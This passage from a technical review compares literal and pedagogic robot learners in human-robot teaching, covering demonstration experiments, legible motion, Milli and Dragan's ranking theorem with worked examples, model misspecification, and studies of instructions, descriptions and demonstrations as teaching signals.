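Malik and colleagues paired simulated humans with robots trained to expect a different kind of human, to separate the human's contribution from the robot's. The cooking task had three ingredients and four recipes. A perfectly rational pedagogic human got the right meal every time, both with a pedagogic robot and with a literal robot that expected her to be rational. When the literal robot expected her to make mistakes, success fell to about 75%. Averaged over all the robots, literal humans succeeded about 70% of the time if they were rational and 41% if they were not.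 Success in this cooking task therefore depended much more on whether the human taught than on whether the robot expected her to teach.

Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot with 12 real people, who cooked with two virtual robots on a screen. They told participants that one robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and the other was an "observer" that would learn by watching them do the task as well as they could. Each person worked once with each robot at each of four levels of difficulty, from two recipes to five.

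Over all levels, the student robot did slightly better than the observer, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). It did significantly better with five recipes, and about the same with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the student robot. Some of that preference may have come from the labels, since participants knew which robot was supposed to be the student.

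Many participants said they had behaved much the same way with both robots. One had picked ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible" whichever robot she was working with. This is some evidence that people teach a robot even when it isn't designed to treat their actions as teaching, although the experimenters had already suggested the idea of teaching to them, and ten of the 12 had a technical background. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary.

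Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, tested all four pairings of ordinary and pedagogic teachers and learners, with programs in both roles. Their simplest task is to draw two balls from a bucket. Drawing pink then orange achieves the first of two goals, while orange then pink achieves both. An ordinary teacher pursuing the first goal uses either order, so an observer can't always tell which goal it was pursuing. A pedagogic teacher pursuing the first goal always draws pink first. An observer could infer the ordinary teacher's goal 82% of the time and the pedagogic teacher's 100%. A pedagogic teacher and learner together reached full success about twice as fast as an ordinary pair.

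The harder task was to arrange three blocks with a simulated robot arm. Suppose the red and green blocks are close together, the blue one is further away, and the teacher wants to show "blue next to green". If it moves the blue block to the green one, the blue block may end up near the red one too. The pedagogic teacher moves the green block to the blue one instead. In situations chosen for their ambiguity, ordinary teachers gave ambiguous demonstrations 64% of the time and pedagogic teachers 9%.

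The learners saw between 100 and 1,000 demonstrations of each goal, and also practised on their own.

| Teacher and learner | Goals inferred, 100 demonstrations | Goals reached, 100 demonstrations | Goals inferred, 1,000 demonstrations | Goals reached, 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, literal | 31% | 50% | 75% | 93% |
| Ordinary, pedagogic | 61% | 85% | 76% | 97% |
| Pedagogic, literal | 50% | 63% | 80% | 95% |
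| Pedagogic, pedagogic | 69% | 89% | 85% | 97% |

With few demonstrations, changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher, the reverse of what Malik and colleagues found. The pedagogic learner also did much better than the literal one with an ordinary teacher, so it might seem that assuming the user is teaching helps even when they are not.

But this learner has no model of the teacher. It earns a bonus whenever it can infer its own goal from its own movements, which trains it to act differently for different goals. It then interprets the teacher's movements by inferring which goal would have led it to move that way. It doesn't assume that the teacher chose a demonstration to be informative, so it can't be misled by a teacher who didn't. The results show that learning to tell goals apart is valuable, but not how a robot that assumes its user is teaching would do with real people.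 The learner also had an unusual advantage, because the teacher told it each time whether it had guessed the right goal.

### When the robot does the showing

The robot can also be the demonstrator. Roboticists call its motion legible if someone who doesn't know its goal can work out the goal quickly, and predictable if it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) found that these two properties can conflict.

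Suppose a robot's hand starts 5 units away from two objects. The green one is 4 units ahead and 3 to the right, and the red one is 4 ahead and 3 to the left. The observer expects short paths and finds longer ones exponentially less likely. If he considers only the shortest way to finish each reach, his belief in a goal is given by

P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(−(length so far + distance left)) / exp(−distance from the start)

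After the hand has moved 1 unit straight towards the green object, the observer gives that object a probability of 69%. If the hand moves 1 unit directly to the right instead, the probability is 77%, but the whole reach is about 9% longer. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that the usual legibility score averages this probability over the whole movement and can give early moments more weight.

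Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, tested this with 432 people recruited online. They asked some participants to stop a video as soon as they knew which of two objects a hand or a moving dot was heading for, and gave more points for quicker correct answers. People averaged 6.75 points for legible motion and 5.73 for predictable motion, a statistically significant but small effect. Random guessing would have earned 2.5.

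Part of the difficulty was that the robot's model of its observers was often wrong. People who watched HERB, a two-armed research robot, did not find its straight reach any closer to what they had expected than its exaggerated one. Dragan and Srinivasa then asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, and each gave a different explanation. One thought it would push against the other object to help it grasp the bottle.

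In a second experiment with 320 people, exaggerating the robot's detour made its goal clearer up to a point, then brought no further benefit. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the first half of the most exaggerated movement were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate detour, and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test with real users. In its system, a person steers with a joystick while the robot guesses which object she wants and helps her reach it. If two objects are close together, the help looks the same for both, so she can't tell whether the robot has guessed correctly and has to keep steering. Liu and colleagues made the robot favour movements that someone heading for the guessed object would be much more likely to make than someone heading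 for the other one.

Twenty people tried ordinary and legible help in a simulation that paused halfway through each trial. With ordinary help, they thought the robot had understood them in 38% of trials, compared with 96% or 99% with legible help, depending on how strongly the robot exaggerated. They could name the object it had guessed in 54% of trials with ordinary help, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and again in 96% or 99% with legible help. Some people found the strongest setting too assertive. Fifteen other people used a real robot arm. Legible help reduced their joystick effort by 27%, but the average reach took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9).

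These results support a robot that teaches its user, but they provide no evidence about one that assumes its user is teaching. The robot here interprets the joystick with the ordinary Boltzmann rule, as if the person cared only about getting closer to the object without much effort.

Another recent approach is to make users better teachers. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, used machine teaching to coach novices demonstrating a movement skill to a robot. With only eight demonstrations, the coaching improved the robot's learning by 89% on the skill people had practised, and by 70% on skills they had not seen in training.

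## What happens when the robot is wrong about the human

Pedagogic robots do best in simulations where the human behaves exactly as the robot's model predicts. In a real kitchen, the user may be teaching the robot, just making soup, or doing a little of each. Milli and Dragan asked whether it is worse for a robot to mistake a teacher for someone who is only doing the task, or the reverse. They proved a theorem about this, tested it on coloured-tile demonstrations collected by Ho and colleagues, and concluded that the literal robot is the safer choice. The theorem supports a narrower conclusion than theirs, but the data were less favourable to the pedagogic robot than the theorem predicted.

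### The four pairings in order

Call the literal human H₀, the literal robot R₀, the pedagogic human H₁ and the pedagogic robot R₁. U(H, R) is the payoff that a human and a robot share, which can be either the reward they end up with or the accuracy of the robot's inference. Milli and Dragan prove that in any common-payoff game

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

So a pedagogic pair does best, followed by a pedagogic human with a literal robot, then a literal pair, and finally a literal human with a pedagogic robot. The proof has one step for each sign:

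1. The pedagogic robot is the best response to the pedagogic human, so she does at least as well with it as with the literal robot.
2. The pedagogic human starts from literal behaviour and improves on it for a literal robot, so that robot does at least as well with her as with a literal human.
3. The literal robot is the best response to the literal human, so she does at least as well with it as with the pedagogic robot.

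The assumption that the robot is a best response to the human is strong, because it means no other robot would earn more with her. To meet it, the robot normally needs a correct model of her and a correct prior over what she might want. The assumption about the human is much weaker. She can be irrational in any way, as long as trying to teach a literal robot does not leave the pair worse off than if she had simply done the task.

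Even the weaker assumption can fail. Milli and Dragan mention a common formula in which the teacher picks each demonstration with probability proportional to the exponential of the literal learner's belief in the truth. In the grass example, a teacher who followed this formula would trespass about a third of the time when the grass was off limits, because a demonstration that leaves the learner with no belief in the truth still gets a weight of exp(0) = 1. A literal robot would learn less from her than from someone who was just walking home. Real people might make similar mistakes by accident, like the participants in Cakmak and Lopes's study who thought they were teaching well but started their demonstrations too close to the goal.

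The same proof works at every level of the recursion. For example, it still holds if we replace the literal robot with the pedagogic one, and the pedagogic robot with one that expects its teacher to be teaching a pedagogic learner.

Experiments with artificial teachers partly fit the ranking. *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022) reports that a learner benefits from pragmatism if its tutor is pedagogical, as the first step of the proof requires. In a longer follow-up study, *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, the pragmatic learner also did better than the literal one with an ordinary teacher. This doesn't contradict the third step, because neither learner in that study has a model of its teacher to respond to.

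### What the ranking implies on the grass

The grass example shows how large these differences can be. Suppose that "allowed" and "off limits" are equally likely, and score the robot by squared error:

error = (belief in "allowed" − truth)²

where the truth is 1 if the grass is allowed and 0 if it is not. Take the literal pair. When the grass is allowed, she crosses it half the time and the robot makes no error. The other half of the time she takes the pavement, the robot's belief ends at 1/3, and the error is (1/3 − 1)² = 4/9. When the grass is off limits, the robot again ends at 1/3 and the error is 1/9. The average is

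1/2 × (1/2 × 4/9) + 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/6

The pedagogic robot with a literal human is wrong only when the grass is allowed and she happens to take the pavement. That is a quarter of all cases, but the robot is then completely wrong, so its average error is 1/4. All four pairings come out as follows:

| Average squared error | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1/6 | 1/4 |
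| Pedagogic human | 1/18 | 0 |

Milli and Dragan compare the two mismatched pairs, here 1/18 and 1/4, and conclude that being wrong about the human is worse in one direction than in the other. But those two numbers involve different humans, and a designer can choose only the robot, so the designer has to compare robots paired with the same human, along a row. The literal robot is better by 1/12 with a literal human, and the pedagogic robot is better by 1/18 with a pedagogic human. The theorem guarantees that each robot does better in its own row, but it doesn't determine which has the larger advantage.

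The theorem does imply a result about the worst case. The literal robot's worst error is 1/6 and the pedagogic robot's is 1/4, so a cautious designer who knows nothing about the user and must choose between them should choose the literal one. The proof also shows that no robot of any kind has a better worst case than the literal robot when the human might be either literal or pedagogic. This is because no robot can do better with a literal human than the literal robot does, and the literal robot does at least as well with a pedagogic human as with a literal one.

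A designer who has some idea of how often users teach may care more about the average. If a fraction q of them teach, the average errors are

literal robot: q/18 + (1 − q)/6
pedagogic robot: (1 − q)/4

These are equal at q = 3/5. The table also includes a robot that knows q and weighs the two readings accordingly.

| Share of users who teach | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot | Robot that knows the share |
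|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| 1/2 | 0.111 | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| 3/5 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.083 |
| 9/10 | 0.067 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| All | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

The pedagogic robot is therefore the better choice if more than three users in five are teaching. The same threshold applies to a single user who means to teach but sometimes fails. If the grass is allowed and she fails to cross it more than one time in five, the literal robot is more accurate on average. Lapses this frequent are fairly common. In the first grid game that Ho and colleagues ran, people with a partner passed up the clearer route about two times in five.

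The figure of 3/5 depends on the example, however. Suppose the grass is allowed in three cases out of four, both robots know this, and each gets a point for guessing correctly after one walk. The literal robot guesses "allowed" even after seeing someone keep to the pavement, so it is right 75% of the time with either kind of human. The pedagogic robot guesses "off limits" after the same walk, so it is right every time with a pedagogic human and 62.5% of the time with a literal one. Compared with the literal robot, it gains 25 percentage points with a pedagogic human and loses 12.5 with a literal one, so it does better on average if more than a third of users are pedagogic.

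The results also depend on how reliably the robot expects a teacher to cross the grass. The numbers so far are for a robot that expects her to cross whenever she can. A robot that expects the Bayesian teacher, who crosses three times in four, still gives a 1/5 chance that the grass can be crossed after seeing her walk on the pavement. Compared with the literal robot, its error is only 1/75 higher with a literal human and 1/90 lower with the Bayesian teacher. The threshold is then 6/11, close to even odds, and the designer's choice of robot matters much less.

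### The test on real demonstrations

To test whether the ranking holds for people, Milli and Dragan gave both robots the demonstrations from the coloured-tile game, in which half of the participants were only playing and half were also teaching a partner. The robots started by treating the eight possible reward functions as equally likely, updated after every move, and finally guessed the most probable one. The literal robot modelled people as favouring moves that lead to more points. The pedagogic robot used the 2018 model by Ho and colleagues, in which the demonstrator also gains from increasing a literal observer's belief in the true reward function.

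The mismatched pairs came out as the theorem predicts. The literal robot was significantly more accurate with people who were teaching than the pedagogic robot was with people who were only playing. But the full order was different:

1. Literal robot, people who were teaching
2. Pedagogic robot, people who were teaching
3. Literal robot, people who were only playing
4. Pedagogic robot, people who were only playing

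When people were trying to teach, the robot that expected teaching did slightly worse than the robot that didn't, which reverses the expected order of the top two pairs. Milli and Dragan point out that this supports the literal robot more strongly than the theorem does, since it would make the literal robot the better choice whatever the human is doing. The difference was not statistically significant, but the pedagogic robot still had no detectable advantage, even with the people it was designed for.

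The pedagogic robot did poorly even though the test favored it. Milli and Dragan took the settings of the human models from Ho and colleagues, who had chosen them as the best qualitative match to these same demonstrations, so the robot was using a model already adjusted to the people it had to interpret. The pedagogic robot did beat the literal robot when both learned from simulated teachers who followed the model exactly. Its poor result with real teachers must therefore come from differences between them and the simulated ones.

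The experiment covers only one small grid and eight reward functions, and different settings might have changed the order of the top two pairs. The scoring also ignores how confident the robot is. A robot that puts 51% on the right answer gets the same credit as one that puts 100% on it, and a confident wrong guess scores no worse than a hesitant one, even though overconfidence is the main danger of the pedagogic reading. In the grass example at even odds, the two robots would get the same score, because both guess "off limits" after a walk on the pavement and "allowed" after a crossing.

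Human observers of the same demonstrations did slightly better when they believed someone was teaching them. This particular model of teaching may have caused the problem, rather than the expectation of teaching itself.

### People who teach some of the time

In the theorem, the pedagogic robot does best of all with a pedagogic human and worst of all with a literal one, while the literal robot's two results lie in between. If people who are told to teach are somewhere between literal and pedagogic, the pedagogic robot's performance should drop more than the literal robot's. Milli and Dragan proposed this explanation for their result and tested it in two ways.

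The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people who were only playing, while the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those told to teach. Each group had about 30 people, so the true figure for teachers could be anywhere from roughly 50% to 85%. Some people apparently ignored the instruction to teach or did not know how to follow it.

They then simulated a population in which 70% of demonstrations came from the pedagogic model and the rest from the literal one. The pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, which implies that it was right about only two-thirds of the literal demonstrations. The literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

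The second test let each person switch between the two ways of acting from one move to the next:

P(action) = α × P_pedagogic(action) + (1 − α) × P_literal(action)

For the people who were told to teach, the best single value of α was 0.5, but even α = 0.01 or α = 0.99 fitted far better than either pure model. Suppose one model gives a move a probability of one in a million and the other gives it 1/2. Adding 1% of the second model to the first makes that move about 5,000 times as probable. Over a hundred ordinary moves, the same addition lowers the probability of a person's behaviour by at most a factor of three. The improvement at 0.01 and 0.99 therefore suggests that each pure model gives almost no probability to some of the moves real teachers make.

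When every simulated person had α = 0.5, and so taught half-heartedly, the pedagogic robot was still right 97% of the time. When Milli and Dragan gave each simulated person the value that best fitted a real participant, the robot's accuracy fell to 90% again. These individual values tended to cluster towards two extremes, so this population mixed people who mostly taught with people who mostly didn't.

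This explains only part of the result, as Milli and Dragan acknowledge. At 90%, the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one. In the grass example, too, the pedagogic robot does better when 70% of users teach, with an average error of 0.075 against the literal robot's 0.089. Real teachers must therefore also depart from the model in other ways that hurt the pedagogic robot more. Milli and Dragan could not identify them, and they regard robustness to such unknown departures as the best reason for choosing a literal robot. A model of teaching can miss habits like the zigzags in Ho and colleagues' other grid game, which their model did not predict.

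### Better predictions and worse inferences

Milli and Dragan tried to repair the pedagogic robot by giving it the mixture model, which predicted the teachers' moves much better than either pure model did, but the robot's guesses did not improve. They also used a small table of invented data to prove that a model that predicts behaviour more accurately can make a robot's inferences worse.

Suppose a robot wants to know whether someone is making tea or coffee, and it sees the first thing she picks up. On three mornings she made tea, and on six she made coffee. The robot has two models of her, which agree about tea and disagree about coffee:

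| | Teapot | Kettle | Coffee beans |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she did on tea mornings | 2 times | 1 time | never |
| What she did on coffee mornings | never | 2 times | 4 times |
| Both models, if she wants tea | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 1, if she wants coffee | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, if she wants coffee | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches her behaviour exactly. Its predictive likelihood, the probability it gives to everything she did when the robot knows her goals, is

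(2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³ ≈ 0.0033

For model 2 it is (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ ≈ 0.0008, four times lower. Now the robot has to work backwards from what she picks up to what she wants, and it starts each morning at even odds. The teapot and the beans settle the matter under either model, so only the three kettle mornings count. On one of these she wanted tea, and on the other two she wanted coffee. Model 1 finds tea and coffee equally likely after seeing the kettle, while model 2 gives tea 1/3 and coffee 2/3. The inferential likelihood, which is the probability that the robot gives to her true goals, is therefore

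model 1: (1/2)³ = 0.125
model 2: (1/3) × (2/3)² ≈ 0.148

Model 2 predicts her worse and reads her better. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3 instead of 2. That would give about 0.099 and reverse the comparison, but it is a slip, and the corrected number supports the claim.)

The example works because the robot's prior is wrong. The robot assumes that she makes coffee and tea equally often, but she makes coffee twice as often. If the robot had started at 1/3 for tea, model 1 would also have concluded 1/3 and 2/3 after seeing the kettle, and would have scored 0.148. Model 2 does better only because its mistake about the kettle cancels the mistake in the prior. This is probably not what happened on the coloured tiles, where each person gave eight demonstrations and an even prior over the eight reward functions was presumably right.

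But there is a more general reason why the two kinds of accuracy can come apart. Bayes's theorem lets one split the probability that a model m gives to an action x under a goal θ:

m(x | θ) = m(θ | x) × m(x) / p(θ)

The robot needs the inference m(θ | x). The term m(x) is the probability the model assigns to the action across all goals, and p(θ) is the prior. A model can raise its predictive score a great deal through m(x) alone. If teachers often zigzag for reasons unrelated to which tiles are safe, a model that includes zigzags will predict their actions much better without improving the robot's inference about the tiles. So if two models are both imperfect, the one that predicts people better may not be better at inferring θ.

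This may be why the pedagogic robot did not infer more from the teachers, even though it used the model that described them better. Milli and Dragan suggest that designers could instead fit a model directly to recover people's goals as well as possible. That is harder to compute, because the robot's belief in one goal depends on how well every other goal would explain the same behaviour.

### When more evidence does not help

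The grass example has so far given the robot one walk to learn from, and it might seem that a wrong model would matter less after a hundred. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out a general way to study this. It describes the learner's model of the human as a function f from reward functions to behaviour, and the human's actual behaviour as another function g. If her true reward function is R*, the learner settles on some R_H that satisfies

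f(R_H) = g(R*)

The model is misspecified if f and g differ. It is robust to that mistake if R_H is still equivalent to R* or, in a second version of the definition, close enough to R* under some distance measure.

The equation can also fail to have a solution, and then more evidence may not help. Suppose a pedagogic robot allows for occasional slips. It expects the human to cross the grass on 99% of her walks if the grass is allowed, and on 1% if it is off limits. The grass is allowed, but she is a literal human and crosses it on about half of her walks, which doesn't match either rate. Each crossing multiplies the robot's odds on "allowed" by 99, and each walk on the pavement divides them by 99. If the robot starts at even odds, then after nine crossings and eleven walks on the pavement it is at 9,801 to 1 against "allowed". Two more crossings would bring it back to even odds, and another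 two would put it at 9,801 to 1 in favor.

If she slightly prefers the pavement and crosses the grass on 40 walks out of 100, the pedagogic robot becomes practically certain that the grass is off limits. A literal robot with the same allowance for slips has no doubt that the grass is allowed, because it expects her to cross on half of her walks if it is allowed and on 1% if it isn't. The literal robot also gets the right answer in the end with a pedagogic human, whether she crosses almost always or almost never. In this example, more experience makes up for the literal robot's mistake about the human but not for the pedagogic robot's.

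No model of people is exactly right, so it matters how much errors in the model affect what a robot infers about their goals. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small biases in a person's behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward function, but these biases have to be adversarial, meaning chosen to do the most damage. They also prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward function grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the human. They checked these results on control tasks, with both simulated and human data.

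The grass example shows both results on a small scale. The pedagogic robot takes a walk on the pavement to rule out "allowed" only because its model gives that walk a probability of exactly zero when crossing is allowed. If a real teacher takes the pavement 5% of the time when she could have crossed, the model is only slightly wrong about her, but on those walks the robot is completely wrong about the grass. Averaged over many first encounters, however, the robot's squared error is half her lapse rate, or 0.025 here, and it grows steadily as she gets more careless, so improving the model should reduce the average error.

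The literal robot can also be wrong in ways unrelated to teaching. Milli and Dragan's ranking compares a robot's results with only two types of human, so it may not hold for a person who is neither. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested simulated people with various systematic biases, using tasks that included randomly generated decision problems and driving. When the robot knew which bias a person had, the bias sometimes hindered its inference and sometimes helped. The robot did much worse when it assumed that everyone followed the Boltzmann rule, and this loss was much larger than the differences between biases.

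In one example, a person who can plan only a few steps ahead takes a poor reward nearby because she doesn't see a better one further away. A Boltzmann robot assumes that she considered both, so it concludes that the reward she took can't be much worse than the one she left. The literal reading is safer than the pedagogic one, but it is still a strong assumption.

### Accuracy and control

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, besides accuracy, a user needs to be able to change the robot's belief about what she wants. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what she does, whether or not its model of her is accurate, and that this gives her more control over the outcome. In their block-building task, shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. If a literal robot initially assigns a probability below 1/3 to her wanting A, it builds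 B whatever she does.

Their argument concerns what a user can achieve if she knows how the robot will interpret her. A literal user who wants B doesn't mind whether she places her block at the side or on top. If she places it at the side, the pedagogic robot takes this as a request for A and completes the wrong shape, whereas the literal robot would have given her B.

We can also work out the four pairings for this task, assuming perfectly reliable players and a robot that starts with a probability of 0.2 that the user wants A. The middle columns assume this prior is correct and users want A one time in five. The last two assume users want A half the time, so the robot's prior is wrong.

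| Right shape built | Literal robot, A wanted 1 in 5 | Pedagogic robot, A wanted 1 in 5 | Literal robot, A wanted 1 in 2 | Pedagogic robot, A wanted 1 in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 80% | 60% | 50% | 75% |
| Pedagogic human | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

When the prior is right, the results follow Milli and Dragan's ranking. Each robot does better by 20 points with the kind of human it assumes, so the pedagogic robot does better on average if more than half of users teach. When the prior is wrong, the pedagogic robot does better with both kinds of human. The theorem does not cover this case, because with a wrong prior the literal robot is no longer the best response to the literal human. The literal robot keeps its initial belief and builds B every time, while the pedagogic robot goes by the user's block and at worst misreads half of the people who want B.

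Lazarski and Fernández Fisac are therefore right that the pedagogic reading can help even with users who aren't teaching, but in this task it helps only if the robot starts with a mistaken belief about what people want. With literal users, the pedagogic robot does better when more than a third of them want A. If fewer do, it does worse, because it reacts more strongly to choices that those users never meant as signals.

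## Instructions, descriptions and praise as teaching signals

The robots in the last section learned by watching people. People also teach by giving instructions, explaining what makes something good, and praising or scolding a learner afterwards. A pedagogic reading helps with some of these signals and slightly hurts with others. The difference seems to depend on how much the teacher leaves unsaid.

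### Advice about mushrooms

In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) had people guide tourists who were picking mushrooms. Each mushroom has a colour and a texture, and its value is the sum of the two:

| Green | Red | Blue | Spotted | Solid | Striped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | −2 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Only the guide knows these values. A tourist faces a patch of three mushrooms, and the guide can give one piece of advice. An instruction names a kind of mushroom to take, such as "take the spotted red one". A description gives the value of one feature, such as "green is worth 2". Some tourists visit only this patch, while others go on alone to one or three more patches that the guide can't see.

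A literal listener obeys an instruction if that mushroom is there, and otherwise picks at random. If it hears a description, it rules out all values that contradict it and then usually picks whichever mushroom looks best. Instructions therefore work well in the patch the guide can see and poorly elsewhere. "Take the spotted green one" names the best mushroom of all, worth 3, but only one patch in three contains it. In the other patches the listener's random picks average −0.375, so over all patches it earns

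1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × (−0.375) = 0.75

A tourist who is told "Green is worth 2" earns about 1.3, because three patches in four contain something green. A tourist who knew all the values would earn 1.75.

The pedagogic listener asks which values would have led a helpful guide to give this advice. If the patch holds a spotted red, a striped red and a solid blue mushroom, and the guide says to take the spotted red one, the listener infers that spots are probably better than stripes. It can use this in the next patch even if there are no spotted red mushrooms there. Its model of the guide is the Boltzmann rule applied to

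U = (1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in a random patch

where H is the number of patches the tourist will visit.

Ninety-nine people each advised 28 tourists. They favoured instructions for tourists who would visit only one patch, and descriptions for the others. Sumers and colleagues then calculated what each kind of listener would earn in an average patch after hearing this advice:

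| Listener | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pedagogic, assumes one patch | 0.83 |
| Pedagogic, assumes four patches | 0.91 |
| Pedagogic, knows the number of patches | 0.93 |
| Pedagogic, infers the number from the advice | 0.94 |

The averages combine two opposite effects. Compared with the literal listener, the best pedagogic listener gained 0.42 on the 1,203 instructions but lost 0.07 on the 1,569 descriptions. Both differences were statistically significant.

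The gain comes from turning an order about one mushroom into information about all of them, and the loss from a wrong assumption about the guide's honesty. In the model, the guide cares only about what the tourist earns, which gives her a reason to exaggerate. When one of three mushrooms is spotted, the literal listener picks it 91% of the time after hearing that spots are worth 1, and 99.5% of the time after hearing that they are worth 2. The pedagogic listener therefore doesn't take the stated value literally, and after hearing that spots are worth 1, it still thinks they may well be worth 2. But the real guides almost always gave the true value, so the pedagogic listener discarded accurate information.

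By these figures, a listener who read instructions pedagogically and descriptions literally would have averaged about 0.97, better than any listener in the table. Sumers and colleagues suggest a related improvement, which is to model a guide who values truthfulness as well as the tourist's reward.

They also tuned the model's β on the same advice they used to test it. This probably matters little, since the best listener outperformed the literal one at every value they tried from 1 to 10. A more important limitation is that every participant was trying to help. The experiment shows that a listener can benefit from assuming people are teaching, even if it is somewhat wrong about how they teach. It can't show what happens when nobody is teaching, which is the case that worries Milli and Dragan.

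Literal obedience has a further disadvantage when the listener can also learn for itself. Sumers and colleagues simulated listeners that made 25 picks and saw what each mushroom was worth. Compared with always picking the best mushroom available, a listener with no advice lost 12.1 points in total, the literal listener lost 10.2, and the pedagogic ones lost between 9.4 and 9.8. More than half of the instructions named a mushroom that was the best only in its particular patch. A literal listener told to take solid green mushrooms keeps taking them even after it has good evidence that spotted green ones are better.

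### When the teacher leaves something out

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) reported an earlier experiment in which a pedagogic reading helped most with descriptions. Teachers could type anything to a learner who was steering a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes. Only the teacher could see what the shapes were worth. Across 104 pairs of people, 63% of rounds included praise or criticism, 34% included a description, and 6% included remarks on what the learner should have done instead. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and move on to praise as the learner improved.

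Another 148 people taught one of three computer programs. The literal program measured how positive each message was, worked out which features it referred to, and looked for values that would explain the result. "Yellow is bad" counted against yellow, while "good job" counted in favour of whatever the robot had just collected. The pedagogic program also treated a mention without a judgement, such as "pink circles", as a recommendation, and assumed that features the teacher didn't mention were not worth pursuing.

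The literal program scored 34.7% of the maximum and the pedagogic program 42.8%, close to the human learners' 44.3%. The humans had an advantage because they could see their scores, which gave them more information about the values. The third program, a small neural network trained on the human conversations, scored 35.0%. When Sumers and colleagues tested the programs on recorded descriptions alone, the two added assumptions raised the score from 40.6% to 58.2%.

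The two experiments' results probably differ because of what the teachers left out. The mushroom guides chose descriptions from a menu that made them state a value, so a literal listener had all the information they meant to give. People who type freely often leave out the value, and a literal program learns nothing from a message like "pink circles". The pedagogic listeners also made different assumptions. The one in the chat game expected teachers to be brief and relevant, as people generally are, whereas the one in the mushroom game expected them to say whatever would earn the most.

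The key-and-door game that Ying and colleagues studied fits this explanation, although the teachers there communicated by placing objects. The literal model of the user failed mainly where a key's distance from the doors didn't show which door it opened. In one maze, the model gave two doors equal probability, while people were about 90% sure of one of them. The pedagogic model favoured the same door, though less strongly than people did. Designers sometimes gave up a little efficiency to avoid such ambiguity. When the most convenient tray was equally far from two doors and a slightly less convenient one indicated the right door, designers were divided between the two trays.

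### Showing and telling

Words also rely on the teacher and learner seeing the same things. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, tested this with another version of the shape-collecting game. Some teachers saw the colours and shapes that the learner saw as well as the value of each object, while others saw only the values. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent a chat message or replayed the round while the learner watched. The 164 pairs had these average total scores after all ten rounds, out of a possible 186:

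| | Teacher sees colours, shapes and values | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstration | 98 | 105 |

People who played alone without seeing the values also averaged 59, so chat from a teacher who couldn't see the colours and shapes was no better than having no teacher. Such teachers wrote about positions, for example that the top left corner was the best, which helped the learner little on the next map. Demonstrations worked equally well whether or not the teacher could see the colours and shapes, since the learner could see what the teacher was collecting.

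When demonstrating, most teachers tried to get the highest score, even though their points didn't count and they could have picked up a single object to show its value, or a bad one as a warning. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of people who played alone and could see the values (p = 0.35).

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) then varied how complicated the rule was. The simplest rules used one feature, such as "blue objects are good". Harder rules combined two, so that solid pink and hollow blue objects might be good and the rest bad. The hardest used three. At the end, the learners in 208 pairs said which of the eight kinds of object were good. The regression results imply that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high for learners taught by chat as for those taught by demonstration with the simplest rules, 2.3 times with the middle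 ones and 3.6 times with the hardest. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, although the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.045).

A second experiment with 284 pairs hid the colours, shapes and fill from some teachers. As in 2020, this made teaching by chat much worse but had little effect on demonstrations. Three-quarters of the demonstrations earned the highest score for the round, and this share did not differ significantly between conditions.

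These people were teaching, but they mostly demonstrated as literal humans would, which could mislead a pedagogic learner. Suppose the rule is that solid pink and hollow blue objects are good, and the richest corner of the map contains only solid pink ones. A teacher who wants the highest score collects those. A literal learner allows that hollow blue objects might be good too, since the teacher had no time to visit another corner. A pedagogic learner reasons that a teacher with the two-part rule would have shown both parts, so it becomes more confident in the wrong rule, that only solid pink objects are good.

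Teachers in the coloured-tile task did make an extra effort to be informative. They knew exactly which three facts their partner lacked and had time to show them all, whereas the teachers here had eight seconds. This may explain the difference, but the experiments did not test it.

### Praise and the dog that never goes inside

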